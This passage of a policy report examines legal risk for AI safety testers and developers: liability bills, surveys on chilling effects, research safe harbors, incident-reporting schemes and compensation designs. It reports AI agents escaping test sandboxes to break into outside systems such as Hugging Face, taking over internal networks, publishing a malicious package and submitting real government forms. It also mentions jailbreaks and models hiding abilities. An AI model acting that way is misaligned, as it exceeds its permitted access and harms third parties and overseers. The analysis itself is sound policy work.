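The more serious objection is that developers might disclose less. When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Anthropic later found three more only by reviewing its old transcripts. If disclosing such a failure had been close to confessing to a federal crime, Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to advise against the review. A bill that punishes escapes without requiring anyone to report them could therefore leave the public knowing less.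 Congress could reduce this danger by adding a duty to report escapes, including those that cause no injury, and perhaps some protection for companies that comply.

A less punitive bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for using agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of their actions. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Courts could still use them to decide what care to expect from developers and whether they had been negligent. But the standards would mainly cover agents in ordinary use, and developers also need to know how to contain an agent whose refusals they have deliberately removed.

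Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will then control the committees that decide which bills advance. At the hearing, Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, so duties to test now have better prospects. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, but his liability bills already have Democratic partners. President Trump, who has urged Congress to hold back on regulation, can still veto any bill it passes.

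## Evidence that legal risk changes what people test

Senators who want developers to pay when their agents escape and researchers who ask for safe harbors both assume that legal risk changes what testers do. This assumption is hard to check because the most important effect would be tests that nobody ran. Most of the evidence comes from computer security.

### Interviews with researchers who had faced legal risk

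The fullest evidence comes from Park and Thomas's interviews with 36 researchers, who described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by disclose.io. Disclose.io campaigns for legal protection of security research, and the study recommends its services to companies, so the group has an interest in the findings.

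Pisaniello and colleagues report that contract law worried the researchers far more often than anything else, because essential research often seems to break a product's terms of service. The CFAA came second, followed by the copyright statute that contains section 1201, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Fraud comes up when a researcher uses a false identity, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to different people. If AI testers have similar worries, narrowing the hacking laws would not address the most common one, contract law.

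Some researchers had abandoned projects or left a research area. One said of a conference presentation, "I just bowed and pulled the talk." Others found security flaws and told nobody, which the study calls stockpiling. Three said someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. An AI tester who keeps a jailbreak to herself creates a similar danger, because the developer doesn't know to fix it and a criminal might buy it.

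Researchers also changed how they worked by collecting less data, avoiding products that came with a contract, or publishing anonymously. A legislator would welcome some of these changes, because collecting less data protects the people whose data it is.

Some researchers carried on despite the risk. One lawyer said that companies had often dropped their threats as soon as the researcher had a lawyer, so some of the chilling effect may come from a lack of legal help as much as from the law itself. Researchers who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry, which suggests that a student with a chatbot account is easier to deter than a developer's own staff.

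The study can't show how common any of this is. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that the data are "not comparable in a quantitative sense". The call for volunteers, *Research on legal risk experiences*, was for people who had "experienced legal risks under US or UK law". It also covered good experiences and cases where nothing came of the risk, but a researcher who had never thought about the law had no reason to reply.

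### Surveys of security researchers

Three surveys provide figures. A working group convened by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, produced *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016). *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) responded to a software industry group's argument that researchers had little evidence of a chilling effect. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists.

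| Survey | Respondents | Had received a legal threat | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 researchers | – | 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 researchers | 22% | Over 38% had decided against studying a target because of legal concerns |
| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | About half | 44% said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work |

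The surveys in the table recruited people differently, so their results don't show that legal threats more than doubled in nine years. Doe and Whittaker advertised theirs as a survey about threats, which probably attracted people who had received some. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to answer questions about the "challenges" of their work, without mentioning the law.

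The 2017 survey is the most useful of the three because it covered how people choose what to test. It listed legal concerns alongside four other reasons for passing over a target, such as a lack of computing equipment or the time a project would take. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the other reasons, on average. About half had feared legal action at some point, and 52.7% of those had dropped or changed a project because of it.

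That comes to about 26% of the sample, or fewer than 30 people. Only 8% of those invited gave usable answers. If nobody else invited had ever changed a project, the share would fall to about 2% of everyone invited. The true share is surely higher, but the survey can't show by how much.

A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had made them skip a target. Some may have answered carelessly. Others may have avoided risky targets so consistently that they never had anything to fear. If so, asking about fear would miss the people the law deters most.

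The NTIA survey is about disclosure, and it suggests that many more researchers worry about legal action than keep their findings to themselves. Although 60% of respondents mentioned legal threats, 92% generally coordinated disclosure with the company or a third party, and only 4% typically told nobody. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was not a barrier in itself but might push researchers away from their usual practice. It also expected people already familiar with disclosure to be overrepresented in the survey.

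In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of respondents who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. Some of the others had no say because their employer didn't want to risk a lawsuit.

People under the same law can also behave differently. Gizmodo described a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, in which some researchers avoided any product with terms of service because they feared prosecution under the CFAA. Others thought the terms were unenforceable and kept working. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling has since made the first group's fear less reasonable, so better legal information might lead them to resume some of the research they gave up.

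#### Asking for permission

A researcher could try to avoid legal risk by asking the company for permission first. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested this by having two academics and two independent researchers write to 75 randomly assigned companies. Of the 53 requests the team could analyse, companies granted 13 of the 33 from academics and two of the 20 from independent researchers. Most of the companies that agreed wanted advance notice of the findings, and four wanted editorial control over the published report.

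Random assignment makes this comparison more convincing than the survey answers, but only four people made requests, so their personal reputations may have affected the result. Three others agreed to take part and then withdrew, and two of the recruits feared retaliation from companies that they dealt with regularly or that funded some of their projects. Contracted AI evaluators depend on developers in much the same way, so some may prefer not to ask permission to run an awkward test.

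### Evidence from AI testing

These studies mainly covered software flaws, and there is much less evidence on AI testing. The clearest evidence comes from Riana Pfefferkorn, who found that legal risk was hindering red-teaming for child sexual abuse material. But this kind of testing may itself be a serious crime, so legal risk may not deter ordinary jailbreaking as much.

Account bans also provide evidence, since a ban interrupts the work of the person who receives it. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at four companies but did not count how many other people avoided testing after hearing about one. The artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended kept opening new accounts, so even repeated bans don't deter everyone.

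Contracted evaluators have mostly complained about problems other than legal risk. In a July 2026 Axios article, nobody blamed the law, and testers complained of short testing windows, high costs and having to share a single access point, which quickly hit its usage limits.

This suggests that time and access often limit evaluators before legal risk does. An evaluator with three days to examine a model may not reach the legally risky tests. But the article was about whether testing could keep up with the models, so it might have left out legal risk even if that had affected the testing. A confidentiality agreement might also stop an evaluator from saying that it had cancelled a test, and the evaluator may fear losing access more than any other penalty for breaking the agreement. Miles Brundage and his co-authors warned that evaluators might turn down the most dangerous systems, but that is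 still a prediction. No evaluator in this evidence names a test that its lawyers stopped.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

More is known about what developers did after their agents broke into outside systems, because they published dates and details. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company stopped its ExploitGym hacking tests on 20 July and then blocked the evaluation from running. It also cut off outside network access for the containers its research agents worked in. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. Hacking tests did not restart automatically, even the less risky ones.

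Security concerns are enough to explain these decisions. On 19 July, agents were still gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own network, so the company had good reason to stop even if nobody could sue. Legal risk was another reason to stop. Until 20 July, OpenAI could say it didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, but it could hardly have said that about an attack in a later run. Because OpenAI had both reasons to stop, these decisions don't show how much legal risk contributed.

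The law's influence is easier to see in the investigation. OpenAI worked with outside lawyers and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often use this arrangement to improve their chances of keeping an investigation privileged, as Target did after its data breach. The arrangement affects who can read the findings more than which tests the company runs. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour and published its own long report, which a company concerned only with lawsuits would probably not have done.

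OpenAI increased some kinds of testing. It searched millions of records of past training and evaluation runs for similar misbehaviour. It also built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Counting only the tests that OpenAI stopped would exaggerate the decline in testing.

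#### The August pause

*OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 11 August that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on testing Astra, an unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the company's largest planned training run remained suspended, but smaller runs and evaluations continued. If fear of liability for tests had been the main reason for the pauses, OpenAI would more likely have cut evaluations first.

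OpenAI said it paused the training to keep the technology safe, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The break-in was one cause, but tests had also indicated that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework and calls for safeguards during development as well as at release.

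California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so by August OpenAI may have had a legal duty to strengthen its safeguards before continuing. If so, the law changed OpenAI's behaviour by holding it to its own framework, without anyone threatening to sue over a test. Political pressure may also have contributed, since members of Congress had announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. But OpenAI also had a good security reason to slow down, and its statements don't show how much each motive mattered.

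### Why Anthropic looked through its old tests

Anthropic's response is harder to explain by legal self-interest. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Also on 23 July, it stopped all its hacking evaluations after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations.

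Anthropic disclosed the failures to the evaluator Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and to the public on 30 July. None of the victims had complained, and reviewing the transcripts was likely to create evidence against Anthropic, so a company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits could have left them unread. The review and disclosure are the best available evidence that a developer may look for its own failures and disclose them despite the legal risk.

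It is still one company's decision, and Anthropic had other reasons to make it. One of its models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it, so somebody else might have traced the attack. Being exposed weeks after OpenAI's admission would have looked much worse than coming forward. The announcement also compares the two companies' incidents in a way that favours Anthropic. Warning the victims could reduce the harm, and with it any damages Anthropic might have to pay.

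The company said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which accepts the work without quite admitting legal fault. It promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and to apply stricter checks to the outside firms that run its evaluations. Those checks could make testing safer, but they could also raise costs for small evaluators. The announcement did not include a date for restarting the hacking tests.

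Both companies made their disclosures about two months before LASST filed the first known suit against OpenAI over the break-in, and more than three months before California sued, which limits what can be learned from them. A lawyer advising on a similar review today could point to a state complaint that uses a company's own admissions against it. The LASST suit did not end all disclosure, since Anthropic disclosed its model's false police tip in October, after the suit was filed. California alleges that OpenAI, by contrast, gave the state's investigators mostly public information.

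The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The firm was writing about the danger of such incidents, but two disclosures also don't establish that developers are generally open about them. Outsiders could not distinguish a developer that reviewed its transcripts and kept quiet from one that never checked.

### Tests that nobody counted

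The surveys could overstate the problem if people who have received threats are keener to answer, or understate it if people who left the field because of legal trouble no longer read the mailing lists. The size of either effect is unknown, so it is unclear whether the 38% in the 2017 survey is too high or too low.

No one has a list of the tests that researchers considered and rejected. A student who drops an idea after reading the terms of service leaves no record of it and may forget it within a month. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues point out that a researcher may also have several reasons for dropping a project and be unable to separate them. For example, a student might blame the law for a project she would have abandoned anyway when exams began.

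The surveys also lack a comparison group of similar researchers who faced no legal risk, so they can't measure how that risk affected what people tested. The figures don't separate careful tests from reckless ones either, so they can't show whether the public lost anything when a researcher abandoned a test.

### An experiment that could measure the effect

A university could recruit 450 people who want to test AI models and ask each to submit a plan before learning which legal terms will apply. Each plan would mark one test that the researcher considers valuable but legally risky. These plans would supply the missing list of tests that people considered. The university would then assign the researchers at random to three groups of 150:

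- Group A works under the developer's ordinary terms.
- Group B also gets a promise that the developer won't close accounts over research in good faith.
- Group C gets the same promise, plus a promise not to sue and a fund for lawyers' fees.

Everyone would have the same payment, the same model access and three months to work. The main result would be the share of each group that ran the marked test. Suppose 60% did so in group A, 68% in group B and 75% in group C. Protecting accounts would then have raised the share by 8 percentage points, and the legal promise and fund would have raised it by another 7. With groups of this size, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference between A and C at the usual level of statistical significance, but it would be too small to measure the 8-point and 7-point differences reliably.

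Reviewers who don't know which group a researcher was in could rate how carefully that researcher worked. The university should also record whether the researchers reported what they found, since legal protection might encourage disclosure without changing what people test.

The experiment would probably underestimate the effect. A developer that agreed to take part would be friendlier than most, and people in group A might guess that the developer was unlikely to sue participants in a study it had approved. An ethics committee might also object to leaving group A exposed to account bans.

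Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing companies that adopt safe harbors at different times. Suppose outsiders' published tests of one company's models rise from 40 to 60 in the six months after it adopts a safe harbor, while tests of a similar company's models rise from 40 to 50 without one. The safe harbor would account for about 10 of the 20 extra tests, provided both companies would otherwise have seen the same increase. That condition fails if the first company also raised its bug bounties in the month it adopted the safe harbor.

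Neither method can reveal much about leading developers' internal tests, because there are too few of these developers. An outside auditor could instead log every dangerous test that staff propose, with the reason for each cancellation, and compare the entries before and after a change in the law. But a claimant could demand the log in discovery. An entry showing that lawyers had cancelled a test because of what it might reveal would be damaging evidence, so staff would have an incentive to record a different reason.

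## Legal designs for protected testing and reporting

A law that protects testers can still leave them exposed to their main legal risk. It might bar prosecution but let a company sue, or protect a report about an accident but not the test that caused it. Its drafters have to decide who qualifies, which acts it covers, which claims it bars, what testers must do in return, and who checks that they did it. Claims can come from prosecutors, regulators or private parties, and few existing designs deal with all three.

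### Research defences in hacking law

Portugal has one of the most detailed defences for researchers. Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect in April 2026, added an article to the country's cybercrime law that exempts some illegal access and interception from punishment if the purpose is to improve cybersecurity. The researcher doesn't need the owner's permission, but she must meet these conditions:

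- She looks only for flaws that she did not create, and means to disclose them.
- She seeks no payment beyond her normal professional earnings.
- She does only what is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting services or altering data.
- She avoids certain methods altogether, including phishing, password theft and malware.
- She immediately tells the system's owner and the National Cybersecurity Centre.
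- She keeps any data she obtained confidential and deletes it within ten days of the repair.

Most of this would suit a Portuguese graduate student who jailbreaks a public chatbot, since her prompts don't disrupt anything. The deletion rule would be a problem if it covered her transcripts, because other researchers need them to check her paper. It is also hard to say when a developer has repaired a jailbreak if a close variant still works.

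Belgium introduced a similar defence in February 2023, and it is now part of a 2024 cybersecurity law. A researcher must act without intent to defraud or harm, and do only what is necessary and proportionate. She has 24 hours after finding a flaw to send a short notice to the owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, and 72 hours to send a full report. She also needs the centre's consent to publish. Academics may find that condition harder to accept than anything in the Portuguese law, although a public agency has less reason than a developer to suppress an embarrassing paper.

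Germany's justice ministry proposed a much simpler rule in November 2024. Access would not count as unauthorized if the researcher intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible for fixing it, and the access was necessary to find the flaw. The governing coalition collapsed two days after the ministry published the draft. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security researchers, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that parliament had changed the law.

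Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no public-interest defence. The CyberUp Campaign, backed by security companies, wants courts to consider whether the research was proportionate, whether its benefits outweighed the harm, and whether the researcher was honest and competent. The government resisted attempts in the House of Lords to add a defence to a 2024 data bill. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government wanted to protect researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Parliament does not appear to have enacted a defence since.

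These defences would give little protection to a developer whose agent escapes from a sandbox. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not break into Hugging Face to find and report a flaw.

### Whether a harmful answer is a vulnerability

All four designs are about security flaws, so a lot of AI safety research might not qualify. The EU directive behind the Portuguese and Belgian cybersecurity laws defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that could harm a system's users "and other persons".

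That arguably includes a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain bomb-making, because a criminal could exploit it to hurt other people. A bias against women's job applications probably doesn't qualify, because it causes harm in ordinary use, without anyone exploiting it. The same problem affects research on whether a model hides its abilities from its developer.

The US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy has much the same gap. A legislature could close it by also protecting tests for unintended or unsafe outputs, as HackerOne's voluntary framework does.

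The student's bigger problem is that these defences mainly protect against prosecution. A developer could still close her account or sue her for breach of contract, which was the most common legal worry among the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed. The defences also don't bind foreign prosecutors, so a Belgian student who tests a model on American servers still has to consider the CFAA.

Congress could void contract terms that forbid good-faith safety testing. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 does something similar for customer reviews, voiding most standard contract terms that forbid customers to post honest ones. Testers would also need a rule that bars companies from closing their accounts in retaliation.

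### The White House's offer to companies that report

The protection most relevant to developers covers reporting an accident. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government.

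The government had only recently begun to plan for such reports. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's unpublished AI framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before their release. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

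A month later, at a closed-door meeting in mid-November, the task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by Emergent, a company that sells AI software-building tools, says the limits would last 12 months and perhaps longer. Officials reportedly argued that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent attributes its account to one unnamed official, and the administration does not appear to have published the advice.

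If the account is accurate, the protection is weak. The task force gave agencies advice, which they might not follow. Federal agencies also can't waive the claims of states or private victims. California's attorney general sued OpenAI within days of the meeting.

Developers may not know which incidents count, either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed AI framework, noted that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident. The time limit adds uncertainty, because a company that reports in the eleventh month might face enforcement in the thirteenth. Similarly, the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that it would expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted.

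At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents.

### How aviation separates near misses from accidents

American aviation has a much older system for voluntary reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems, but many distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year, NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and FAA rules prohibit using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives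 around 100,000 reports a year.

Reporting can also spare a pilot a penalty. The FAA waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The FAA can still record the violation.

Different rules apply to aircraft accidents, which operators must report immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board for investigation. A federal statute bars claimants from using the board's accident reports in suits for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. The board can therefore publish its view of the cause without deciding who should pay.

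An AI version would protect a report that agents had taken over an internal service at OpenAI in June, since nobody outside the company had suffered harm yet. A report of the July break-in would instead be mandatory and would not be protected. That division seems sensible, because reports of near misses can prevent accidents and victims of accidents need to know what happened.

Reporters would be harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists reporters' anonymity as one of seven main design choices. A pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among many thousands, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. Anyone in the field could tell which company was involved from a report about hundreds of agents leaving each other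 notes on a package service.

The aviation system also protects individuals rather than companies. An AI scheme could protect an engineer who admits that she let a suspicious test continue, even if her employer would prefer not to disclose it.

#### When a waived fine is enough

A developer deciding whether to report an incident compares the fine it would avoid with the claims it would invite. Suppose an agent escapes and does harm for which the victims could recover $2 million. The regulator imposes a $1 million fine if it discovers the escape, but waives the fine if the developer reports it. Let d be the chance that the victims and the regulator find out without a report.

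- Staying silent costs d × ($2 million + $1 million).
- Reporting costs $2 million.

With the waiver, reporting is cheaper than silence only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. Without it, reporting would cost $3 million and would never be cheaper. If the fine for silence were $20 million, reporting with the waiver would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was above about 9%. A waiver therefore works best when the penalty for concealment is large and there is a good chance of discovery. The November advice offers relief to companies that report, but nothing in Emergent's account suggests a new penalty for those that don't.

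### What happened when polluters audited themselves

American environmental law offers some evidence on whether leniency encourages companies to look for their own violations. In 1993 Oregon became the first state to make companies' environmental audits privileged. More than 20 states later passed laws that made audits privileged, gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed, or did both.

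The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed audit privilege and offered lower penalties instead. Under a policy it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, it waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. A company without systematic auditing can get that part reduced by 75%. The EPA can still recover any financial gain from the violation in both cases. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

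By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the EPA's policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared these violations with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved paperwork than pollution. An AI developer might likewise report a late document but not an escaped agent.

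*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures such as inspections, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. This suggests that leniency works better with active enforcement than as a substitute for it. In a later study, Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance.

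Other results are less encouraging. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied manufacturing plants in Michigan, where a company had to notify the state of an audit to qualify for immunity. They found no significant effect of audits on long-term compliance with hazardous waste rules. A 1998 evaluation for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that state audit laws had led companies to audit more.

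None of these studies assigned companies to the policies at random, so better-managed companies may explain some of the improvement. Still, together they support lower penalties more than privilege. California could try this under SB 53 by reducing the fine for a developer that discovers a breach of its own framework, reports it promptly and repairs it. The state should keep the full fine for repeated breaches and for those it discovers itself.

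This would help only organisations that face regulatory fines. The graduate student has no compliance programme to audit, and neither lower fines nor privilege would stop a developer from suing her.

### Federal proposals on outside evaluators

Independent researchers have had to look for protection in bills about other subjects. Section 9 of one bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would create a safe harbor for people who study social media platforms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed extending that safe harbor to research on generative AI platforms. The paper also drafted an amendment that would expand the Defense Department's AI bug bounties to cover "unsafe model behaviors" as well as security flaws.

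They argue for legislation because voluntary promises had stalled. Multiple companies had told them that they would not change their policies until the government required it. Court-enforceable protection would also be more reliable than company promises. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers doubted whether recent improvements would last, because many of these improvements depended on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

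Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre are less convincing when they answer the safety objection by saying that testing adds no safety risks, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Their argument is reasonable for a student who reports a jailbreak privately, but the break-in at Hugging Face shows that it is wrong for some agent evaluations. A safe harbor that covers both kinds of testing needs separate conditions for tests that could reach outside systems.

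Congress does not appear to have adopted either proposal. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told the state's governor that safe harbors for outside evaluators could make developers more transparent. They also recommended protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but has no equivalent protection for outside researchers.

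#### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It is unrelated to the July Senate bill with the same short name, which concerns AI-generated abuse material. According to the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include incident reporting, civil penalties and outside checks on developers' work. The announcement does not mention legal protection for independent researchers.

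The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the liability rule covers models under test, it could help a company like Hugging Face, which would struggle to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

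If a government evaluator carelessly lets an AI agent escape, the victim would generally have to sue the United States rather than the employee. Federal law allows many negligence claims against the government, but not claims over policy judgments. A court might decide that running a dangerous test was such a judgment and bar the claim, so Congress should specify who pays for the harm.

Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations check AI models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have required roughly the five largest developers to retain a licensed organisation for ongoing assessment. Contracted evaluators may face these legal risks before either bill becomes law, because the Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31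 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Before Congress decides who pays for a containment failure, the evaluators will need to reach their own agreement on it.

#### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some proposals would protect developers instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer companies in return for outside audits and greater transparency, and liability as a "stick" that also compensates victims.

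The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish their evaluation methods and known failure modes, and update them within 30 days of discovering a new flaw. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose this protection.

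This condition would make test results public but, like other disclosure duties, could discourage testing. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would work better if it required a minimum set of tests, which outsiders could check. It would not apply to an agent that attacks a stranger's server during a test, and it would not help the student.

### Attackers, reckless testers and unpaid victims

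An attacker caught with stolen files might claim to be a researcher. Reporting deadlines make this claim easier to check, because thieves rarely tell the owner and a public agency what they have done. The law should count only reports made before the person knew of an investigation, since an attacker could otherwise report just to avoid prosecution. It should also deny protection to anyone who demanded money for silence or took more data than the test required. For especially dangerous tests, prior approval is safer, as in Britain's scheme for authorised testers of image generators.

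A developer with honest intentions could still be reckless, for example by running a dangerous test in a badly secured sandbox. The aviation and environmental programmes deal with this by refusing leniency for repeated or serious violations. An AI law could also make protection depend on precautions taken before the test.

In October 2026, federal agencies published guidance that a law could use as a standard. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) These practices fit tests like OpenAI's unusually well, but they cover only incidents, so a law would also need standards for the sandbox. A developer should lose protection if it restarts a test after an escape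 without finding out how the agents got out.

The hardest objection to immunity is that it can leave victims without compensation. A patient harmed when a doctor uses a faulty model may still be able to sue the doctor, but a company attacked by an agent that escaped from a test may have nobody else to sue. The company never agreed to take part in the test and may not even know it was attacked.

#### Compensation without prosecution

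Legislators could protect testers from prosecution and still let outsiders recover their losses. Antitrust law does something similar. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid prosecution if it meets the Justice Department's conditions, which include efforts to compensate victims. If it also helps victims with their lawsuits, it generally owes them only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

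This design would protect the student from prosecution and from any claim by the company whose model she tested, as long as she followed the rules. An outsider harmed by her test could still sue her for negligence, but she would owe nothing if she had taken reasonable care. If she had been careless, insurance arranged by her university or a fund paid for by developers could cover the loss, because most students could not afford to.

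The law would waive regulatory fines and punitive damages for a developer that had followed agreed precautions, reported the escape promptly and warned the victims. The victims could still claim compensation and use the underlying facts as evidence, even if the text of the report were inadmissible. They should also be able to recover purely financial losses, which negligence law often excludes.

Protection from prosecution would currently help this developer little, because an accidental escape probably isn't a CFAA offence. It would help far more if Congress passed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make careless developers criminally liable. Adding the protection to that bill would give developers a reason to report escapes they might otherwise hide.

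This arrangement would cost developers more than full immunity, so some would still keep quiet about escapes. Heavy fines for concealment should help, but only if somebody has a reasonable chance of discovering the escape. Full immunity would probably produce more reports, but victims would bear the losses and developers would have less reason to improve their sandboxes.

### The designs compared

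| Design | Status in December 2026 | Who and what it covers | Main conditions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese defence | In force | Researchers who access systems to find security flaws; bars prosecution | Immediate report, no disruption, deletion of data | Contract claims, account bans, research on bias |
| Belgian defence | In force | Much the same | Notice within 24 hours, full report within 72, consent to publish | Much the same, plus limits on publication |
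| German draft | Not enacted | Researchers who intend to report a security flaw | Access necessary to find the flaw | Account bans, research on bias |
| British proposal | Not enacted | Researchers who find and share vulnerabilities | Safeguards not settled | Probably safety research unrelated to security |
| White House advice | Reported, apparently unpublished | Companies that report critical incidents; limits federal regulatory liability | Voluntary report | State and private claims; no help for the student |
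| Aviation reporting | In force, for aviation only | Individuals who report safety problems; waives FAA penalties | Inadvertent violation, report within ten days | Accidents and crimes; hard to make anonymous in AI |
| EPA audit policy | In force, for pollution only | Companies that disclose their own violations; cuts fines | Prompt disclosure and repair, no repeats | Private claims; mostly minor violations disclosed |
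| State audit privilege | In force in some states, for environmental audits | Companies' audit records | Vary by state | Hides evidence from victims; little sign of more audits |
| Social media safe harbor extended to AI | Proposed | Independent researchers on AI platforms | Good-faith research rules | Account bans; needs extra rules for agent evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators; developers liable to third parties | Federal safety standards | No announced protection for independent researchers |
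| RISE Act | Not enacted | Developers whose products professionals use; bars some civil claims | Published evaluations, updates within 30 days, no recklessness | Escaped agents, independent researchers |
| Compensation without prosecution | A possible design | Researchers and developers; bars prosecution, fines and the tested company's claims | Precautions, prompt report, warning to victims | Needs insurance and penalties for concealment |
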